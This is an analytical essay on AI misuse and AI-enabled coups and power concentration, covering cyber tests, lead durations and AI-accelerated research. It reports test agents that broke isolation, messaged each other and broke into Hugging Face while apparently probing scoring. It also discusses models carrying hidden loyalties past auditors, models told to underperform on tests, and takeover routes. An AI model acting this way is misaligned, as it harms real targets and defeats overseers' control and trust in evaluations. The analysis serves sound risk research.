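Real attacks have no control group, and it is easy to credit AI with too many of them. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant, but those totals cover attacks of every kind. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission without explaining what the AI contributed.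 Neither article can support an estimate of uplift, because neither separates AI's part from the attackers' own work.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was a real break-in, though not a case of misuse. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

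Nobody at OpenAI directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident is good evidence of capability because the target was a real company rather than a test range. It is also evidence that AI doesn't always obey, a possibility left out of the comparison between misuse and power concentration. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in the institute's own tests, in which agents took sustained action against real people. A list of "AI attacks" that includes such cases without identifying a human attacker mixes misuse with loss of control and makes misuse look more common than it is.

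### What "Critical" means

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The level below, "High", covers models that remove existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

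OpenAI was judging its own product when it concluded that both Astra models meet the threshold, but the Zero Energy result gives that conclusion some outside support. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. The "Critical" level describes what a model can do without restrictions. It doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use the model that way or how much damage would follow, so it isn't a forecast of catastrophe.

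### From break-ins to catastrophe

No cyber attack has killed people on the scale feared from a pandemic. NotPetya, one of the costliest attacks in history, spread through companies worldwide in 2017 and did more than $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. That is well short of "severe harm", which OpenAI's framework defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

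Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. He expects AI to make large effects more likely, mainly by relieving the shortage of experts. His argument is plausible, and the range results support the part about expertise. But an attacker with plenty of expert labour might still be unable to predict how long a power cut will last or how quickly engineers will restore supply. The range tests don't measure this, because they end once the attacker controls a network.

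Some researchers try to estimate the remaining steps. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts with a model of attacks that use little or no AI, based on past cases and threat intelligence, then uses benchmark scores to adjust parts of it. Cybersecurity experts estimated the adjustments for one scenario, and the team experimented with language models as estimators to cover more scenarios. The method makes the assumptions visible, but like the forecasts of a human-caused outbreak, its results depend on judgement where measurements are missing.

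Tests of offence alone leave out what defenders gain from the same models, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge. A company can use a model to find and repair its own weaknesses before an attacker exploits them, though how much this helps depends on how fast it acts. By July, AISI had found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders with early access to a closed model therefore have a few months before many attackers can use something similar. A firm that repairs flaws within hours could benefit a great deal from those months, but one that has ignored known weaknesses for years may gain nothing, and the attacks the NCSC has seen rely on such weaknesses. No test so far measures the net effect across a whole economy, and a claim that AI favours attackers needs evidence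 about repairs as well as break-ins.

### Evidence about both risks

Zero Energy bears on power concentration as well as misuse, because cyber offence is among the abilities that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say could enable a coup. A group that could break into military and government systems might disable forces that would otherwise resist it, or take control of their weapons. The objection to prioritising power concentration counts cyber tests only as evidence about misuse. The claim that nobody has seen any of the capabilities behind the coup scenarios is also at least partly out of date for cyber offence.

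AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, while the public gets versions that refuse advanced cyber requests. The people best placed to use a model without those safeguards are inside the company that makes it, or in a government that has an arrangement with that company, and they are also the people in the scenarios of exclusive access. In this respect, the range results are closer to what insiders could do today than to what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do.

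Criminal misuse grows when break-ins become cheap and many people can attempt them, so a low cost per run and a short delay before open models catch up matter a lot. A coup depends more on whether a few people can overcome the country's best-defended systems while their opponents have weaker AI. Success on a simulated network with no security team is little evidence that they could, and cyber ability alone wouldn't give them soldiers, legitimacy or lasting control.

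Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst gave a 50% chance that AI would soon have the cyber ability needed for a particular coup scenario, and the 2026 tests raised this to 90%. If nothing else in the scenario changed, its probability would be 1.8 times as high. Zero Energy may justify a much smaller change for military networks. But an analyst who raises the estimate for cyber misuse after such a test and leaves the estimate for a coup unchanged should be able to explain why the result doesn't apply to the coup.

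## Breaking a coup or lock-in scenario into claims that can be checked

Every event in a coup scenario depends on conditions that people can look for, even though nobody can test the scenario as a whole. Listing those conditions separately shows which ones need AI that doesn't exist yet, which depend on decisions by armies and governments, and which matter only to the most extreme scenarios.

### From a story to a chain of claims

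Forethought's report on coups includes a short story set in 2030. The US government puts all its most advanced AI work into one programme, Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that carry this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

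Readers can assess a coup or lock-in scenario more usefully by asking what would have to be true for each event to happen. If they ask only whether the scenario sounds realistic, they will mostly be judging the plot.

1. One project has much better AI than anyone else, including the people who inspect its work.
2. Its leader can replace the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him.
3. Those systems can plant a loyalty that survives testing and passes to later systems.
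4. The armed forces use enough autonomous weapons built with that AI to take control of a capital.
5. The weapons obey him over their official commanders, and no other force stops them.
6. He is willing to try.

A claim is checkable if someone can describe an observation that would count against it. "AI becomes powerful enough for a coup" isn't checkable because it only restates the conclusion. Researchers can check the claim "Auditors can't find a loyalty that a developer has hidden in a model" by hiding one and asking auditors to look for it.

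Different claims need different evidence. Claim 3 concerns capability, and researchers can study parts of it in the laboratory. Claim 4 concerns what armies buy, so the evidence is in contracts and budgets. The history of people in similar positions is a better guide to claim 6 than any test of AI.

The Prometheus story can't be more likely than its least likely claim. But a coup can happen in other ways. A president who already commands the robots could use them without any hidden loyalty, or a group could hack robots it didn't build. Showing that claim 3 is false would refute the Prometheus story but not these other two.

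### The three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's three risk factors are all ways for a small group to manage without the human support that power has always required.

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse an order or leave. A workforce of AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that check if AI can do the jobs, institutions give it those jobs, and it follows the leader even when the leader breaks the law. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly obedient by default, because governments and armies will face pressure to make it follow the law. It worries more about unclear instructions, such as an army in a hurry training robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Testers could check how such a system responds to unlawful orders, but they would struggle to define the correct response to a constitutional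 crisis in which courts and ministers disagree about what is lawful.

A secret loyalty is harder to check for because its designers want it to stay hidden. In April 2025, Forethought thought that planting one unnoticed in a prominent model would be very difficult, because the deception researchers could train into models was basic and easy to discover, and the training took a lot of technical work. That could change if AI systems did the work of building new AI, because no employee would then have to know about the loyalty. Auditors might also have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to the training data. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too, so the claim is a prediction that concealment will improve faster than detection.

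Exclusive access could develop in two stages. First, the number of leading projects could fall because costs rise, whoever first automates AI research progresses faster, or a government centralises the work. Then a chief executive within a project could demand unmonitored use of the best systems while AI replaced the staff who once needed access to them. Observers can count the leading projects and measure how long companies use their models before releasing them. But a small group might hide what its best model can do, or tell a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests. Low scores are weaker evidence of safety when the developer has a reason to want them.

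The risk factors also reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workers obey without question can order them to plant a secret loyalty, and exclusive access makes that loyalty harder for outsiders to find. An analyst who finds one factor should therefore consider the others more likely.

### The routes to a coup

The simplest route is a flawed command structure. An army replaces soldiers with robots that put the head of state's orders above the law, and the head of state orders them to seize power. The arrangement doesn't have to be secret. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson says that current US law might allow robots to be programmed simply to follow the commander-in-chief. American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, so replacing them could remove an obstacle to a coup.

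If a military AI has a secret loyalty, the order could come from someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of the company that supplied the AI. Armies will inspect the weapons they buy, but inspecting them at purchase may be too late if the AI systems that designed them were already disloyal. The danger is greater if one developer supplies most military AI, because there may be nobody else with the expertise to check its work.

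Hacking could work even against an army with a sound command structure and no hidden loyalties. The attacker would have to disable or take over many systems at once, which seems plausible only if they share software. Forethought argues that they might, because one developer's AI could design most of them in a rush and reuse components. A few flaws would then expose most of the force. An analyst should therefore check how varied the software is, as well as how skilled the attackers are.

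Unlike flawed command, secret loyalties and hacking, a secret build-up doesn't require an army that has already deployed autonomous weapons, because the group makes its own. Private armies have always been hard to hide, since they take many people a long time to assemble. AI that designs weapons and robots that run factories could change that. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company with automated factories makes tiny drones to neutralise key officials when the government tries to break it up. This route requires the most from AI, because it needs both weapons research far ahead of the state's and manufacturing without people. Neighbours and tax officials would notice an industrial base of that size, though its owner could claim it was civilian until the last moment.

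A coup can succeed with the support of only part of the army. Davidson told AXRP that he finds the theory in Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* fairly convincing. Singh argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters who capture a radio station and a few important buildings, then announce that the army supports them, can succeed with a minority of soldiers if nobody contradicts them. Davidson thinks that 10% of an automated force could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

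But whether that 90% stayed inactive would depend on how the robots were designed. Robots don't fear ending up on the losing side, and an army could program most of them to defend the legislature. The number of weapons that plotters control is therefore weak evidence of whether a coup would succeed, unless we also know what the remaining weapons would do.

AI could also assist familiar kinds of coup and democratic backsliding, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their own power one by one. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce tax or licensing rules selectively against opponents. A leader could also replace with AI the civil servants who might refuse or report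 an improper order, including those who run elections. If the state drew most of its revenue from AI companies, it would depend less on its citizens, as happens in some oil-rich countries.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of the military relies on the same AI adviser for strategy. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad support. This message would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station Singh describes, and the plotters wouldn't need robot soldiers.

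AI could help with some parts of backsliding while being much less advanced than the military routes would require. A system that searched tax records for offences by opponents could be useful even if it were worse than a human investigator, because it would be so cheap. The objection's first premise, that coup scenarios need capabilities nobody has observed, is therefore strong for robot armies and secret build-ups but weak for these parts of backsliding.

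### Which scenarios need decisive strategic advantage

The most demanding capability in this debate is decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that what counts as such a lead depends on the situation. A technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

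World domination by definition requires an advantage over the rest of the world, which one country could gain by outgrowing all the others combined. A head of state who commands an automated army doesn't need that advantage, because they only have to overpower opponents in one country and could do so with AI no better than what other countries have. This route does require mass deployment of autonomous weapons, which is a separate claim with different evidence.

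Hacking and secret build-ups fall in between, because the group needs a large lead over its own country's defenders but not over the combined forces of the world. The belief that no actor could ever dominate all the others is a good reason to reject stories of world conquest, but it has little bearing on whether a president could dissolve a legislature.

### Can gradual progress produce it?

In early discussions of decisive advantage, one project improved its AI so suddenly that nobody could respond. Many people find a gradual take-off more likely, with AI transforming the world over several years while many countries and companies share the progress. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) assumed a gradual take-off for the sake of argument and estimated at least a 30% chance that one project could still gain such an advantage.

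He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give as large an advantage as 30 years did then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leading project could keep its own discoveries secret while using everything that others published, so it could stay ahead without producing more than the rest of the world combined.

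Kokotajlo later withdrew a central part of this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project is 90 ideas ahead of a rival that finds 30 ideas a year. Its lead is three years. If general progress becomes ten times faster, the rival finds 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. Faster progress therefore shortens the project's lead as well as the lead it needs.

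How much the lead shrinks depends on where progress comes from. If every project kept all its ideas secret, each would speed up in the same way on its own, and the leader would stay three years ahead. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rival gets nearly the same boost and the gap in time closes. Keeping a three-year lead would then be almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

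He still believes that faster progress reduces the lead required, and that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably have a large enough lead. In the review, the scenario is still possible, but it depends on how much research one actor does alone, which outsiders can at least estimate. People who cite the 2019 essay without the review are relying on an argument its author rejects.

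### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) argues that once AI and robots can do nearly all work, output can buy more workers, which produce more output, so growth would speed up as an economy got larger. The post models this as Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size, Y(t) its size at time t, and k a constant. Under this equation, an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so a large economy pulls away from a small one.

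In an invented example, two blocs start at sizes 60 and 40. When the larger doubles to 120, the smaller has grown to 60, and the larger bloc's share has risen from 60% to 67%. When the larger reaches 600, the smaller is only at 100, and the larger bloc's share is 86%. The equation eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe part of the process.

Trade makes this harder for a single country. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, and other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Forethought thinks the US could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. The US and its allies together already produce more than half. But Forethought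 calls its post speculative and notes that most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth significantly.

### From a national coup to global lock-in

Forethought's post presenting the coups report suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the country with the most advanced AI and expand from there. This adds several claims to the chain. The coup has to happen in the leading country, the new rulers have to stay in power, and the country has to keep its lead and extend it until it could dominate the rest of the world combined. The rulers then have to use that advantage, and the resulting order has to last.

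AI could help rulers keep control of a country. Davidson told AXRP that a military government in Ghana handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with its rule. Rulers who could replace uncooperative workers with AI would be less vulnerable to this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime could copy the values of its AI supporters unchanged, so loyalty need not fade with each generation. This makes long-lasting national rule more plausible, though outsiders could still bring it down.

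The inference is weakest where it moves from control of one country to dominance over the others, because a coup proves that the plotters were stronger than their domestic opponents, but not that their country is far ahead of the next one. In the comments on the post, one participant argues that AI capable of a coup would already be very advanced, so a country with a big lead could probably soon overpower its rivals too, but concedes that this doesn't work "if the international race is very tight".

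A coup could also change the size of the lead. A country would have to stop its technology from spreading in order to outgrow the rest of the world, and Forethought thinks American companies competing for foreign customers would make this hard. Rulers with obedient AI running the government and economy could forbid the sales. But a coup might also drive away allies whose help the lead depends on. No country can currently make advanced chips alone, and the US would lose a great deal without machines from the Dutch company ASML. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, so a coup in the leading country is poor evidence by itself that global lock-in would follow.

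### Why rivals might never fall that far behind

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". Its three main assumptions are that automated AI research gives the leader an advantage that nobody can close, that the leader turns this advantage into weapons and other decisive technology, and that it uses them to neutralise its opponents. People who hold the paper's "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work, but deny that it will let one actor prevail over all the others.

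A country with nuclear weapons can lose a conventional war and still destroy its attacker. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes between "subnuclear dominance", which subdues opponents without upsetting nuclear deterrence, and "strategic monopoly", which overturns it. Superior drones or cyberweapons would provide only subnuclear dominance. A monopoly might require finding every nuclear submarine and mobile launcher, or shooting down every missile, because the missiles from one submarine could destroy several cities. AI might make these tasks possible, as proponents argue, but the claim that it can do each one needs its own engineering evidence.

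Physical work may also slow the leader down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the fastest progress in fields like mathematics and computer science, and much less where experiments are slow or expensive. Someone still has to test a weapon and build thousands of copies. Proponents answer that robots will build more robots, and that a country could accept a temporary drop in output if its economy later doubled every year or faster. The second answer assumes the explosive growth that sceptics doubt, so it should persuade only people who already expect that growth.

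Rivals could copy the leader, which Forethought considers the most convincing objection to its own argument. It points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Other countries can also take apart the chips and robots they buy. Much of the manufacturing might happen abroad, because that is where most factories and workers are. If German workers used American AI to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. The UK AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, which is consistent with rivals being able to catch up.

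A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AI replaces the people who know the secrets. The commenter argues that even a small country could then outgrow the world if it had a large enough head start and others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. These are demanding conditions, and the reply doesn't cover the period before AI replaces those people.

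Hendrycks and colleagues expect those other countries to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, but admit that maintaining it could take care.

Sabotage works only if rivals notice the project in time, can damage it, and are willing to risk war. Countries have held back from such attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the US considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. The threat of sabotage may still deter an open bid for dominance, but it is less likely to stop a hidden one.

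These doubts make the claim of decisive advantage much harder to defend than the claim of an automated coup, and a sceptic can reasonably give it a low probability. But the obstacles they point to would mostly protect foreign countries from the regime, not its own citizens. France's nuclear weapons, for example, would not help an American legislature surrounded by robots. Physical bottlenecks would also help at home, because an army has to build its robots before anyone can misuse them. Fast followers would too, if the legislature, courts and opposition could use comparable AI.

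### Judging the whole family by its most extreme member

The typical error at this step is to reject every concentration scenario because the most extreme one seems unbelievable. For example, a critic doubts that one person could rule the world forever, because of nuclear deterrence or rival AI companies, and concludes that all power concentration is science fiction. The error is recognizable when the critic's reason for doubt is unrelated to the claim they reject.

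Some scenarios in this family are much milder. In Qureshi's summary of their interview, Hadshar warns about gradual changes that could concentrate power without any coup. Someone sceptical about decisive advantage should expect less harm from the family as a whole, because a dictatorship in one country affects fewer people and outsiders may help to end it. But that scepticism isn't by itself a reason to think such a dictatorship is less likely.

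Proponents make the same mistake in reverse when they treat evidence of surveillance or democratic backsliding as evidence of permanent world rule. That evidence supports the claims those scenarios share, such as a leader's ability to do without reluctant officials, but it doesn't support the claims about rival states.

The table separates the main claims so that a reader can accept some and reject others. A precursor makes a claim more likely without proving it.

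| Claim | Needs decisive strategic advantage? | What would count as a precursor |
|---|---|---|
| A leader can use AI to dismantle checks on their power | No | AI selects political opponents for investigation, or replaces officials who could refuse orders |
| A head of state can seize power with an automated army | No, but it needs mass deployment of autonomous weapons | An army fields large numbers of robots that one person can command without a second approval |
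| A developer can take control through secret loyalties in military AI | No, but a large lead over auditors would help | Auditors keep missing loyalties that researchers planted, while one developer supplies most military AI |
| A small group can hack enough weapons for a coup | No, but it needs a large lead over the country's defenders | Most autonomous weapons share software, and a few people have much stronger cyber AI than those defending it |
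| A small group can secretly build its own force | No, but it needs a large lead over the state in weapons research and production | Factories make complex machines with almost no workers, and private weapons research escapes oversight |
| A few people can keep the best AI to themselves | No | Fewer projects lead, they withhold their best models for longer, and fewer staff can use them |
| A regime can hold a country without its people's cooperation | No, unless it has to resist all outside powers together | AI provides most state revenue, and essential services keep running through a general strike |
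| One country can outgrow all the others together | This would be a way to gain it | A country nears half of world output and stops its technology from reaching even its allies |
| One country can defeat all its rivals, including nuclear powers | Yes | It can track nuclear submarines continuously, or its missile defences stop large attacks in realistic tests |
| A regime can lock in its rule over the world | Yes | Rival states give up independent AI programmes and weapons under threat |

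## Checking those claims against what has been observed

By December 2026, AI was speeding up AI research in at least one leading company and had helped the Chinese government suppress protests. But several of the scenarios depend on one company pulling far ahead of its rivals, and no company had done so. No army had fielded robots that could seize a capital, either.

In the table, "present" means people have observed a development in real use. "Partial" means they have observed a weaker version or only part of it. "Absent" means only that no public evidence has appeared, and companies and armies keep a lot secret.

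| Precursor | Grade | What would make it a stronger warning |
|---|---|---|
| One developer is far ahead of the rest | Absent | One company stays on top for a year or more while rivals and open models fall further behind |
| AI speeds up AI research | Present | One company speeds up much more than its rivals and needs few human researchers |
| A few people have exclusive access to the best AI | Partial | A company stops releasing its best models, and most of its own staff lose access to them |
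| AI persuades people better than experts do | Partial | Plotters or a government use it to keep officials obedient during a real crisis |
| AI helps a state control its people | Present | An elected leader uses it to weaken courts, opponents or the press |
| Armies rely on autonomous weapons | Partial | One person can command a large force without anyone else's approval |
| Factories and governments can manage without most workers | Absent | A factory makes weapons with almost no staff, or a state gets most of its revenue from AI |
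| AI systems will help with an illegitimate seizure of power | Unknown | Models that an army or government uses obey plainly unlawful orders in tests |

### How long leads last

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records which model scores highest. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for 100 days.

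The seven-week figure makes the race look a little closer than it was, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for 98, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row. GPT-5's 61 days at the top ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. The uncertainty range for each score spans nine or ten points, so the two models may be equally capable. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Measured by company, leads since GPT-4 have lasted weeks or months.

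The race was still close in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but in Anthropic's own results the Google model scored higher on a test of automated office work. Google's results suggest that at least three companies were competing at the frontier, although later that month Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score and called the frontier a two-horse race.

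Open-weight models are close behind closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or eight points on its index. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, scored 151.6. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4. In *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch AI also reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

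The real gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same were true of Epoch's index, its four-month gap would be nearly eight months. The post also notes that tests can overstate the gap, because open models can score worse when testers run them through outside companies that serve them badly.

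These short gaps are the best evidence against concentration, especially in scenarios where one company or country has to stay ahead for years, for example to outgrow the rest of the world. OpenAI's 194-day lead falls within the 0.3 to 3 years that Kokotajlo originally thought sufficient. But that range assumed much faster progress, and he later accepted that faster progress would shorten leads too.

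The short gaps between AI developers are weaker evidence against the risk of a coup. Plotters might need their advantage for only a few days, so a four-month lead could be enough if they were ready to use it and their opponents weren't. A president who already commands an automated army doesn't need a lead in AI development.

Epoch dates each lead from the model's release, so a company could also be further ahead in private. Anthropic was using three unreleased models during METR's investigation of the company in autumn 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Training on the first had finished in July, so by the end of October Anthropic had kept it unreleased for about three months, longer than the median model spends at the top of Epoch's index. Anthropic's staff therefore had an advantage over the public, but not necessarily over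 OpenAI and Google, which presumably had unreleased models of their own.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development. Outsiders therefore depend on evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure was for August, up from below 1% in February.

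The 26% is easy to misread. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The figure also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. AI could lead a quarter of the tasks without leading any of those that delay the rest.

METR has better evidence on speed. It examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff for 11 weeks, and in November it concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's previously published figure of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models.

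METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, but was much less sure of that number. If progress went from one unit a year to two, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2.

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number in informal polls on the company's chat system. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as quickly may still wait a week for a training run to finish.

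Even the doubling is uncertain, because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and so may exaggerate how much the models have improved. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. And Anthropic removed from the public version of the report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing this evidence would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. He accepted that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check and promised that the company would publish its own analysis.

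So the precursor is present, but in a mild form. METR heard at Anthropic that human researchers still did most of the work with AI assistance, although it saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. As long as a company needs many human researchers, an executive with illegal plans has to persuade those researchers to go along or hide the plans from them.

Faster research concentrates power only if it also helps the leader more than its rivals. METR studied one company, so its report can't show whether that is happening. But after Anthropic had spent a year improving its models at about double its old pace, Parekh still scored it level with OpenAI. Perhaps OpenAI sped up too, or Anthropic had been behind and caught up. Either way, using AI to improve AI had not put one company far ahead of the others. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though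 with little confidence, so this comparison could look different by the end of 2027.

### Who can use the strongest models

Companies now often give their most dangerous capabilities to selected customers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before Anthropic released the model to the public. In June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, though a count of disclosures can't show how many.

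OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that OpenAI later released it only to approved security customers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is a milder case. Organisations have to pass a verification programme to use it, but everyone else can buy Fable 5.2, which has most of the same abilities. TecAdmin describes Mythos 5.2 as the same model at the same price, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology.

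Vetting programmes differ greatly from the exclusive access in the coup scenarios, because many organisations pass them. They also give the stronger tools to people who repair widely used software, which should make an army's weapons harder to hack. But someone at the company still decides who gets approved, so a safeguard against misuse can give a small group more control over powerful AI, even when its immediate effect is to help defenders.

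The people with the fullest access work at the companies. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use "internal deployment" for AI that a developer makes available only within its own organisation. They expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, and some never to be released, because a company might gain more by using a model for its own research than by selling it. In their worst case, a company accumulates economic and political power without anyone outside noticing. They also admitted that very little was publicly known about how companies used AI internally.

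So far, AI companies have kept selling access to their models. In November, Anthropic cut the price of its top public model from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word). A company that wanted to keep its best AI to itself would have little reason to cut the price of a model so close to the frontier. Competition is a strong reason to do so, since customers can go to Google or OpenAI instead.

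Access within Anthropic also seems fairly broad. The employees who answered the polls were using the company's most capable internal model, so its leaders hadn't reserved it for themselves. We can't tell from the polls whether a senior executive could use the model unmonitored, the form of exclusive access that worries Forethought most. An outside investigator could check this by asking who can turn off the logs.

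### Persuasion and surveillance

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from AISI and the University of Oxford, found in experiments that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds but wouldn't act on it.

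Persuading people is harder in politics than in an experiment, because voters can ignore a message and opponents can use the same tools. Persuading soldiers to accept a coup is different again, because on Singh's account plotters need everyone to receive the same believable message at once. A chatbot that is very persuasive in private conversation might help, but controlling a channel the whole army trusts would probably help more. The result supports worries about manipulation but only weakly supports the coup scenarios.

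There is evidence that AI helps a government control its people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues matched Chinese government purchases of facial recognition technology with records of local unrest. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that had bought more had less unrest afterwards.

Simply comparing places with and without the technology would be misleading, because officials who expect trouble are more likely to buy it. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little effect on what equipment police choose. Weather that usually led to more protests led to fewer where the authorities had already invested in facial recognition. Companies that won the contracts also went on to develop more software for both the state and private customers, so spending on repression helped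 fund innovation.

This counts against the objection's first premise, because facial recognition is much simpler than the AI in most takeover stories and it has already strengthened a government's control. But China was a one-party state long before it had the technology, and fewer local protests don't mean the government would otherwise have fallen. The study supports the claim that AI can help an existing regime stay in power, but it provides little evidence about whether AI could turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

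### Weapons, factories and obedience

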